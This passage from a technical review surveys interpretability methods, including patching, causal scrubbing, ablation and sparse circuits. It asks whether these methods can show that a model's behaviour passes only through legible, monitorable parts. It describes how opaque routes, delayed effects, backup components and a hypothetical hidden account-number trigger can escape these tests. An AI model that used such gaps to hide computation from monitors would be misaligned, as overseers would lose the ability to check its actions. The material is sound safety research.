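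Suppose a four-dimensional stream holds (2, 0, 0, 0), and the first coordinate is a legible feature. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which is 1 here, so the next block receives the feature as 2. Now suppose opaque components add 2 to each of the other coordinates. The stream becomes (2, 2, 2, 2) and its root mean square becomes 2, so the next block receives the feature as 1, half its earlier value, even though the opaque components left the first coordinate unchanged.

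At the last layer, this kind of rescaling can weaken a preference but not reverse it. In the earlier example, where the safe action has a 4-logit margin, halving the margin would raise the probability of harm from 0.018 to 0.12 if the software samples its action. It would change nothing if the software always takes the more likely action. In earlier layers, the rescaled value goes into nonlinear units, so shrinking it may stop a neuron from activating.

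In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error in a common shortcut for estimating a head's direct effect on the logits. The shortcut multiplies the head's output by the final matrix and treats the LayerNorm scale as fixed. The exact method subtracts the head's output from the final stream, then recomputes the scale and the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the shortcut's average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. After the team removed LayerNorm from the model, the error was zero.

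To remove it, they replaced the measured standard deviation with a constant, one normalisation layer at a time, and trained the model a little after each step. On text from a filtered dataset, the finished models' losses were 0.03 to 0.1 higher than those of the best versions that kept LayerNorm. So GPT-2 models perform almost as well on typical text without this coupling, and a developer who wanted cleaner causal routes might be able to remove it. But the largest model they converted had only 1.5 billion parameters. On the unfiltered dataset, its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, though it failed so badly on a few sequences that its mean loss was 130.

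LayerNorm blocks only one direction. It subtracts the average, so adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change its output. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that LayerNorm's output lacks one fixed direction for every input. In a 768-dimensional stream, information can still pass through the other 767 dimensions.

### Directions with delayed effects

Elhage and colleagues found that the matrices that embed tokens and produce logits mostly use a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. Blocks can use the rest to pass information to one another, and little of that information is directly visible in the next-token logits.

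*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) tested what these other directions do in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda first removed the *prediction direction*, which raises the logit of the token the model is about to predict. Guda then removed a small group of directions along which the stream varies most from prompt to prompt, followed by a second small group with the next most variation. Thousands of directions remained, most of them only weakly aligned with the next-token readout.

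In ten of the models, Guda changed the direction of this large remainder at one early layer while roughly preserving its length. This shifted the next-token distribution by an average KL divergence of 2.8, 50 to 1,000 times the shift from disturbing either small group. Halving the remainder's length instead gave a divergence of only 0.047. The remainder has little direct effect on the logits, so most of its effect must come from later blocks that read it and write elsewhere in the residual stream.

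It also contains almost all of the stream's dimensions, so a large total effect doesn't mean that each direction matters much. Guda also reports that the prediction direction is nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variation, at 84 to 87 degrees on average. This is weaker evidence of a special arrangement, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are usually within about a degree of perpendicular.

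The timing results are a bigger problem for monitoring. When Guda kept disturbing the group of directions with the most variation as the model wrote, the text changed immediately, but disturbing the second group changed it only several tokens later. A test that compares only next-token probabilities could miss this delayed effect. The experiment shows that disruption can be delayed, but it is not evidence that models store plans in those directions.

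### What it means that a layer preserves the prompt

A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer with random weights is almost surely injective from its input to the hidden states at every layer, provided it computes with exact real numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in standard transformers, the state at the last position is almost surely enough to distinguish different prompts, even after training.

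Nikolaou and colleagues' proof starts with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. Because transformers use smooth operations, this function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. They construct one choice of weights that separates the two prompts, which rules out the first possibility. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of being in that set, and they show that this probability stays zero after a finite number of ordinary training steps.

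They also looked for collisions in real models by comparing the last-position states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, both far above their collision threshold of one millionth. Then they built an algorithm that recovers a prompt one token at a time by trying candidate tokens and comparing the resulting states with the observed ones. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds. The algorithm needs one layer's states at every position. The theorem implies that the last position's state is enough in principle, but this work doesn't provide an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state alone.

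Injectivity makes the data-processing inequality nearly useless for a whole layer. Let M be the layer's state and U any opaque value that the network computed before it. M determines the prompt, which determines U, so M contains all the information in U. The inequality then guarantees only that the action can't reveal more about U than U contains, which is true of any program.

Reading fewer dimensions doesn't create a narrow point as long as the numbers are exact. Finitely many different vectors almost surely land on different points when projected onto a random line, so a single real number can identify the prompt. The anger variable that is 0.81 instead of 0.80 is a small example of this.

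Adding noise can restore a meaningful limit. With Gaussian noise, Shannon's formula limits each dimension to ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If the two are equal, 768 dimensions can carry up to 384 bits per position. Reducing that to the 15.6 bits of a single token would take noise about 35 times as powerful as the signal, which would probably ruin the predictions of any model not trained with it. A little noise doesn't help, because Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their recovery algorithm still works if the noise vector is shorter than half the smallest distance between the states that different candidate tokens would produce.

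Rounding the activations, or *quantisation*, also gives a finite limit. If each of 768 dimensions can take only two values, one position holds at most 768 bits, still enough for 49 tokens. A channel that could carry only one token would have about sixteen two-valued variables. The injectivity proof doesn't cover quantisation, so Nikolaou and colleagues tested models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits. They found no collisions, and the smallest distances more than doubled. But they didn't round the activations, so the test doesn't show whether prompts would stay distinct in a coarsely rounded stream.

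The remaining possibility is to count only the information that something can decode in practice. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly distinguishes formal invertibility from having an inverse that someone can find in practice. How much can be decoded depends on the method. An existing gradient-based method recovered none of the prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovered perfectly.

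Researchers test whether a network implements a particular algorithm by finding a map that decodes the algorithm's variables from the network's activations, and then changing those variables. Sutter and colleagues show that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm fits any network under fairly mild assumptions. Their maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, in a task about which of two people receives an object. When they allowed only linear maps, the fit came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. They conclude that some limit on the map is necessary, but that there is no principled way to choose it.

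The choice of decoder is less arbitrary in a bottleneck argument, because the only decoder that can affect the action is the part of the network after the cut. If those layers can't extract a message, the message can't change what the model does, even if a more powerful decoder could recover it. But there is no simple formula for what dozens of nonlinear layers can extract.

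## Patching experiments that trace which routes carry an effect

Researchers have no simple formula for what the later layers can extract, so they run the network and measure which routes carry an effect. They usually start with activation patching, as in the Louvre and Colosseum example. If the output changes, information distinguishing the two prompts passed through the patched place. The change doesn't show where that information went next, because every later component that reads from the patched place receives the new value.

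Path patching gives a component's new value to only some of the components that read from it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that ordinary patching can't tell apart. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. Patching only the direct route from A to the output changes the result in the second structure but not in the first.

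A path-patching experiment has these steps:

1. Choose a reference prompt, a counterfactual prompt and a measure of the output, such as a logit difference.
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
3. Choose a sender and a receiver, which is a later component that reads from the sender.
4. Run the reference prompt again, but compute the receiver as if the sender had produced its counterfactual output. Every other reader still gets the sender's reference output.
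5. Let the receiver's new output pass through the rest of the network, and record how far the measure moves.

Step 4 is simple because the receiver's input from the residual stream is a sum. For this receiver only, the researcher subtracts the sender's reference output from that sum and adds its counterfactual output.

Wang and colleagues patched from one attention head to a few others in 2022. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes and gave it a formal definition. They rewrite the network so that each route has its own copy of the input. For two blocks with skip connections, this gives

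y = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0

Normally all four copies hold the same prompt. To test the claim that the first block doesn't act through the second, a researcher puts the counterfactual prompt in x_3 and leaves the reference prompt in the other three. To test a larger claim in the same way, the researcher gives the reference prompt to the routes that are supposed to be important and the counterfactual prompt to all the others. If the claim is true, the output should stay the same.

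The *average unexplained effect* is the average change over many prompt pairs. The *proportion explained* is 1 minus the ratio of that effect to the average change when every route gets the counterfactual. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that the largest unexplained effect may be a better measure when rare failures matter.

### Patching everything except the legible part

A bottleneck claim fits this format well because it is a claim about routes, namely that only those through the legible part matter. Patching every route that avoids the legible part tests this claim.

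The refund agent from earlier has labelled variables for anger and for a refund request. On the reference prompt, an angry customer asks for a refund, and the logit for "issue refund" is 3 above the logit for the alternative. On the counterfactual prompt, a calm customer asks about opening hours, and the logit for "issue refund" is 1 below the alternative, so the total effect is 4 logits. The researcher then feeds the counterfactual prompt to every route that avoids the two labelled variables, and the lead falls from 3 to 2.5. The opaque routes therefore account for 0.5 of the 4 logits, or 12.5% of the effect, and the proportion explained is 87.5%.

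Losing 0.5 doesn't change the decision here, but it would on a prompt where the lead was only 0.3. So a safety claim needs the size of the change in logits and the margins it would have to exceed, as well as the percentage.

If the contributions of the legible and opaque parts add, the legible routes account for the other 3.5 logits. But the opaque part could instead be a gate that has to open before the legible part has any effect, or a backup that can produce the whole effect by itself. The table gives the output in each case, in logits above the counterfactual run.

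| Prompt given to each set of routes | Contributions add | Opaque gate | Opaque backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference to both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reference to legible, counterfactual to opaque | 3.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Counterfactual to legible, reference to opaque | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Counterfactual to both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a gate, patching either set of routes alone removes the whole effect, so each share is 100% and they sum to 200%. With a backup, patching either set alone removes none of the effect, so the shares sum to zero. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines the interaction between two patched connections as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. By this definition, the interaction is 0 in the first case, −4 for the gate and +4 for the backup.

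The backup is the dangerous case for a bottleneck argument because the legible part accounts for 100% of the effect in the second row's test, even though the opaque part can produce all of it alone. Only the test in the third row reveals this. A bottleneck test should therefore include both *noising*, which patches counterfactual values into the reference run to show what the model needs to keep its behaviour, and *denoising*, which patches reference values into the counterfactual run to show what is enough to restore it.

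Real models contain backups. Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 Small on sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the answer is "Anna". Some heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and when researchers disable them, other heads take over part of the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups made up for about 70% of what was lost. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined noising and denoising on the same task. Where either of two connections was enough, the two almost always came from components with the same function, and removing one had little effect.

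Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, argue that interactions are built into transformers because the residual stream bypasses every component. In GPT-2 Small, patching all 144 attention heads lowered the logit difference on the name task by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads in the published explanation lowered it by about 4.7. Patching more heads would not have had a smaller effect if every head contributed a fixed positive share.

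They also prove that the interaction is at most the product of how far the prompt change moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the later computation curves. So shares nearly add up when the two prompts are very similar. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on a task about the years of a war. This makes testing a bottleneck awkward, because the prompt pairs whose shares come closest to adding up also test the smallest differences.

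### How much of a behaviour known routes explain

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first applied their method to induction, a simple kind of copying. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" because "athan" followed "N" earlier in the text. The standard explanation needs only two attention heads. One marks each token with the token before it, and a later one finds a token marked "N" and copies it.

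They tested this in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLP blocks. The simplest version of this well-known explanation accounted for 28.2% of what the two induction heads contributed to the loss. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%, and letting the heads match a few recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. The researchers then looked at individual tokens where the explanation failed and found that one of the heads also raised the probability of any word that had already appeared. Including the routes for that behavior brought the total to 73.5%, so after three revisions the explanation still left out more than a quarter of the two heads' effect.

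Their result for GPT-2 Small looks much better. On prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number, two of the 144 heads explained 72.8% of the effect, and eight explained 98.0%. But they patched only routes through attention heads and treated everything else, including the MLP blocks, as important. The test therefore shows that few heads matter for this behaviour, but not how much of the effect passes through the rest of the network.

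The score also measures whether the chosen routes are sufficient, not whether they are complete. If a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, any majority of them explains 100% of it, but the components left out may still matter on prompts where the votes differ.

### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests where information travels. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a stricter test that also covers what each part computes. The researcher writes an explanation as a small graph and matches each node to a part of the network. The test then replaces activations in every way that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

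Say the input is three numbers, and the explanation is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks the second in the same way, and component C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), A's activation can be swapped for its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. B's can't, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't. C's activation can come from any input. The method picks each replacement input at random from those the explanation allows, and repeats this for everything upstream. If the explanation is good, these swaps should leave the model's performance intact.

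The researchers tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They measured performance on a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. Their explanation of which three heads matter, together with a detailed account of two of them, recovered 88% of performance. With a detailed account of the third head instead, it recovered 84%, and with both accounts, 72%. The last test combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. On induction in a two-layer model, the simplest explanation recovered 35%, and a revised version recovered 86%.

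These scores can be too high. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the test data. If every angry customer in the data types in capitals, the refund agent's "anger" variable passes the test whether it responds to anger or to capital letters. An explanation can also score too well by ignoring parts of the network that hurt performance on the test data.

Few people have built on the method. One of its authors later wrote that it is fairly annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad because, in the author's view, they really are unimpressive. The author also said the results helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. This is one person's judgement, and commenters pointed to explanations of toy models that hold up well under such tests. Still, 72% is a low score for a bottleneck argument about a model that only checks brackets.

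### Automatic searches and patched weights

Most later methods search for the important connections automatically. Chen and colleagues describe three kinds. ACDC, the best-known greedy search, patches connections one at a time and drops those with little effect. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, which takes far less computation. A third kind uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and newer ones that look for circuits in replacement models built from learned features.

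The usual test of the result resembles the bottleneck test above. For example, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) keeps the highest-scoring connections at their reference values, patches all the others, and calls the remaining circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the effect. The refund agent's legible part would pass with 87.5%. This standard is reasonable for finding the main mechanism, but it lets researchers ignore the rest of the effect, which a bottleneck argument depends on.

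Another recent extension patches weights instead of activations. A component can look important in activation patching just because it passes on a signal that other components produced. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the signal's source by comparing two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers give both models the same input, copy the weights of one head or neuron from the trained model into the base model, and measure how much of an internal "instruction-following" direction this restores. If the base model's similarity to that direction is 0.2, the trained model's is 0.7 and the patched model's is 0.3, the component has closed a fifth of the gap.

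Their results suggest that instruction following starts in early components, that heads in the middle layers gather the signal and pass it on, and that later components turn it into text. For a bottleneck argument, this method could help identify which opaque weights feed a legible variable after a round of training. But it needs a suitable earlier model for comparison and can't locate anything that both models already share.

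### The dispute over patching a single direction

A legible variable is often one direction in an activation rather than a whole component. Researchers can patch just that direction, and they can find one using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can work by opening a route that the model normally doesn't use.

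They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is the third unit plus twice the second. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is dormant because it is always zero, and the third carries the signal. On the input 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). If a researcher patches the third unit with its value for the input 5, the hidden units become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as expected.

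Now the researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first two units. This transfers part of the difference in the first unit to the second, and the hidden units become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again, although the third unit hasn't changed. The patch appears to show that this direction carries the input to the output, but it changed the output by activating the dormant second unit.

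Patching everything except the disputed direction gives (3, −2, 5) and an output of 1, the same as with no patch, so the direction passes the bottleneck test too. But if an opaque component wrote to the third unit, the output would change and the reading of the direction would not, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on that reading.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They trained a direction inside an MLP block on the name task, using pairs of sentences that list the two names in opposite orders. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP block slightly increased that preference. Like the first unit in the toy network, at least three quarters of the dimensions inside this block have no effect on its output. When they removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions,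 the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in the residual stream, and it kept much more of its effect. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a comparable check. They point out that every update to a token position passes through its residual stream, so no earlier component can write the direction there and bypass the patch. However, later heads can still read from other positions.

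Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these cases as ordinary facts about representations spread over many units. They argue that the proposed check also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, they apply it to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they remove the part of that unit's direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The 1.8 depends on not rescaling the shortened direction to unit length. With rescaling, the third unit passes, but so does the disputed direction, so the check can't pick out the right direction in this network either way.

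They also question the evidence from GPT-2. The 46.7% reduction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction could simply have learned to produce that answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance that a large shift in logits matters even when the answer stays the same, since several components may each contribute part of the change. That seems right for a bottleneck argument, because the contributions of several opaque parts can together exceed a margin.

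*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest push the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect tends to select such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one direction in the last state before the output moved the answer about three times as far as swapping the entire input did. Across fourteen models, changing only the training objective, to target the effect of swapping the input, removed most of the excess.

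A successful patch along a trained direction is weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing the result with that of patching the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. This comparison would have raised doubts about the MLP direction, but not about the direction in the toy network, where both patches give an output of 5.

### Differences that the prompts don't contain

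All of these experiments can detect only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country Joe Biden leads. This can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss a component that establishes that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

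Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 Small, on the prompts that end with a number and a hyphen. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. When they patched one particular head using a prompt with a different number, the figure was 88.0%, so the head seemed not to affect whether a number came next. When they instead corrupted the head by adding random noise to the input, which might then no longer represent a number, the figure fell to 82.5%. The head probably helps to recognise that the previous token is a number, which was true of every prompt in the patching test.

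Patching would miss a hidden trigger in the same way. Suppose an opaque component in the refund agent approves any request from an account whose number ends in 7391, and otherwise outputs zero. If no prompt in the test set has such an account number, patching the component replaces zero with zero, and the legible part can explain 100% of the effect on every pair. Patching detects the component only if one prompt in a pair contains the trigger and the other doesn't. The researcher would already have to suspect what the trigger is to build that pair on purpose.

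## Ablation experiments and what their averages show

Ablation can detect a component that does the same job on every test prompt, because the replacement value doesn't depend on the current input. But it doesn't detect the trigger on account 7391. That component's average is very close to zero, so neither zero nor mean ablation changes anything on ordinary prompts.

### Choosing the replacement

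Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual replacements in one notation. A(x) is the component's value on input x, M(x) is the model's normal output, and M(x, a) is its output when a researcher forces the component to the value a. If L measures how far apart two outputs are, as KL divergence does, the damage is

Δ = E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

where E averages over inputs X, and over a if it is random. The four standard ablations differ only in what they use for a:

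| Ablation | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Zero | a = 0 |
| Mean | a = E[A(X′)], the component's average value |
| Resample | a = A(X′), its value on another input X′, drawn at random each time |
| Optimal | a = a*, the constant that makes Δ as small as possible |

There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and search by gradient descent.

None of these four replacements depends on the current input, so each deletes whatever information the component carried about it. They can also do a second kind of damage, which Li and Janson call *spoofing*. The new value may make later layers treat the input as a different one, or put them in a state that never arose in training.

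Suppose a component's value v is 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the rest. The table gives the average squared error in the output for two versions of the later layers.

| Later layers compute | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v − 10 | 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| \|v − 10\| | 81 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the output is 1 whether v is 9 or 11, so v carries no information the model needs. Zero ablation still gives an error of 81, because the later layers don't normally receive a zero. Even mean ablation gives an error of 1, because v is never 10 either.

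Optimal ablation can't do more damage than the other three. Let g(c) be the average damage when the constant c replaces the component's output. Zero and mean ablation each give the value of g at one constant, and resampling gives an average of g over several. Optimal ablation gives the minimum of g, so none of the others can be lower. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the optimal score for the median component was 11.1% of the zero-ablation score, 33.0% of the mean-ablation score and 17.7% of the resampling score, so most of the damage the older methods measured there was spoofing.

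This makes optimal ablation a good test of necessity, because it estimates how well the model could do without the component. But it doesn't give an upper bound on the component's influence, which would have to cover the most damage any permitted value can do. In the first row, the optimal score is 1, but setting the component to zero gives 101. If some input could produce that zero, a bound of 1 would be far too low, so some researchers look for the replacements that do the most damage.

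The choice of ablation method can also affect whether one model looks simpler than another. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) measured circuits, the sets of components that are enough for a behaviour, in image classifiers before and after pruning. With mean ablation, the pruned models had slightly larger circuits. With resampling, the circuits were still slightly larger in one model with 70% of its weights removed, but there was no clear difference for another with 90% removed.

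### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used mean ablation on models they had designed to be easy to take apart. The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which should leave far fewer accidental links between distant layers. They also added one dense part, a table that adjusts the final logits according to the most recent token. It bypasses every layer, but people can read it.

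The team wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, a pruning algorithm learned which nodes to keep, where a node is a single neuron or attention channel, or one coordinate that a block reads or writes. The algorithm minimised the task loss and the number of nodes together, while holding every deleted node at its average over the pretraining data. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. The pruned models were often poorly calibrated, so the team then fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits. They say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

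At a given task loss, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with comparable pretraining loss. The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects a quote mark and another detects its type. A later attention head finds the quote mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

The pruning test shows that a circuit is enough for its task when everything else is frozen. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, freezing only the circuit, and performance collapsed. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) therefore describes the quote circuit as both sufficient and necessary, but adds that large parts of these models' computation remain uninterpreted.

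Better evidence comes from a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested. It averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The pruning algorithm had not fitted the circuit to those inputs, so they were a real test of the explanation.

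The weak point of this test for a bottleneck argument is that it freezes the rest of the network. The main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The test shows that the other 32 don't need to carry anything for this task, but it doesn't show that they never could. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that causal scrubbing has a stricter requirement, that an irrelevant node can take any value it had during pretraining without affecting the result. In their early results, this requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. It is also closer to what a bottleneck argument requires.

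They argue that mean ablation is nevertheless unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unnatural values should hurt performance much more often than they help it. That is reasonable if someone chooses the circuit first and tests it afterwards, but less reassuring when an algorithm searches thousands of nodes for whichever deletions give a good score.

Sparse models of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match frontier models. To partly address this, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two before each block. They also trained hybrids, which switch from one model to the other partway through, to match the dense model's output.

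A researcher can then change one readable channel in the sparse model and use the bridge to apply that change to the dense model. In a 4-layer dense model, changing the channel for quote type sharply raised the probability of a single quote after a double-quoted string. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These preliminary results on two tasks show that a readable channel can steer the dense model, but they don't rule out that the dense model can reach the same answer another way.

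### A replication that found misleading circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, though on the third only two of the three sparse models did, by a narrower margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether they matched what the full model was doing, and found several ways in which they didn't:

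- *A nonsense task.* Drori asked for circuits that continue a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found circuits of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10.
- *Missing attention.* In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and gets the right answer only because the remaining nodes respond to almost nothing but names.
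- *Changed roles.* One node separates questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.
- *The wrong rule.* In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word is "him", for Leo. Drori pruned on sentences where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender, so it wasn't relying on that shortcut. But of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss, many found circuits that got nearly all of those sentences wrong.

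Normalisation is part of the explanation. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm scales up whatever remains, and a few nodes can produce a confident answer that originally took many. When Drori fixed the scales at their original values, the circuits became much larger. The change made them generalise better in one model but worse in another.

Unlike the other study, Drori's used zero ablation, because it gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. A commenter who had run similar experiments had generally found that mean ablation gave the smaller circuits, but called the evidence of changed roles "very crisp". Drori says the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea.

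Another commenter had seen the same problem elsewhere and suggested that pruning can select deletions whose effects cancel out. Suppose two opaque components add 6 and −6 to the logit for "issue refund". Setting both to zero leaves the logit unchanged, but setting only the second to zero raises it by 6. A test that removes the whole opaque part at once would measure their combined influence as zero.

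A circuit can also be enough for a prediction without being the only route to it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts. Fourteen of these circuits kept at least 95% of the original probability of the target word, but removing the circuit from the full model cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some prompts, the circuit reproduced the prediction but much of the probability remained after its removal, so other pathways must have supported the same word.

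### Sparse parts for existing models, and single weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model from scratch. They approximate each dense weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. Every coordinate between A and B then acts as a small unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and a researcher can ablate it separately. For a chosen set of units S, they run two tests:

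- *Keep:* hold every unit outside S at its mean, and measure how much of the task score remains.
- *Ablate:* hold every unit inside S at its mean, and measure how much of the score disappears.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small caused errors to accumulate, giving a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values reduced the loss to 3.44. A sparse model pretrained with about the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it needed 2.9 billion tokens of text instead of 21 million.

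On two of four tasks, removing the sparse-pretrained model's circuit barely hurt performance or even improved it. Sparse training therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit is necessary, although Gao and colleagues' circuits had passed this test on their own tasks. The circuits from the decomposed GPT-2 passed on all four tasks. However, the last stage of training optimized the decomposed model to predict text, not to match GPT-2's outputs, so a similar loss is weak evidence that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

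These tests all begin with a chosen task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead study when a single weight matters across text like the model's training data. They set the weight to zero, find the tokens where the predictions change most, and have a language model write short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

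A rule is checked by keeping the weight only where the rule applies and removing it everywhere else. This should recover at least 75% of the performance lost when the weight is removed everywhere. Keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply should recover at most 25%. The check is then repeated on ten fresh samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 15.0% |
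| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best of these models still have no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a role that the method can't express, because the rules refer only to nearby tokens. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. The weights with the largest average effects were easier to explain, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models had a reliable rule. Most of the unexplained weights therefore have small average effects, but a weight with a small average effect can still have a large effect on rare text.

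### Self-repair

Ablation can also underestimate a component's effect because other components make up for its loss. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads for the name task in 2022. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described later layers compensating for an ablated attention layer, which they called the *Hydra effect*. Rushing and Nanda studied this *self-repair* most systematically in 2024 and concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

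*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the distortion can be. GPT-2 Small normally gives the right name a lead of 2.57 logits. Removing the three main heads that copy the name changes this lead by only 0.28, about a tenth, which understates their contribution because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

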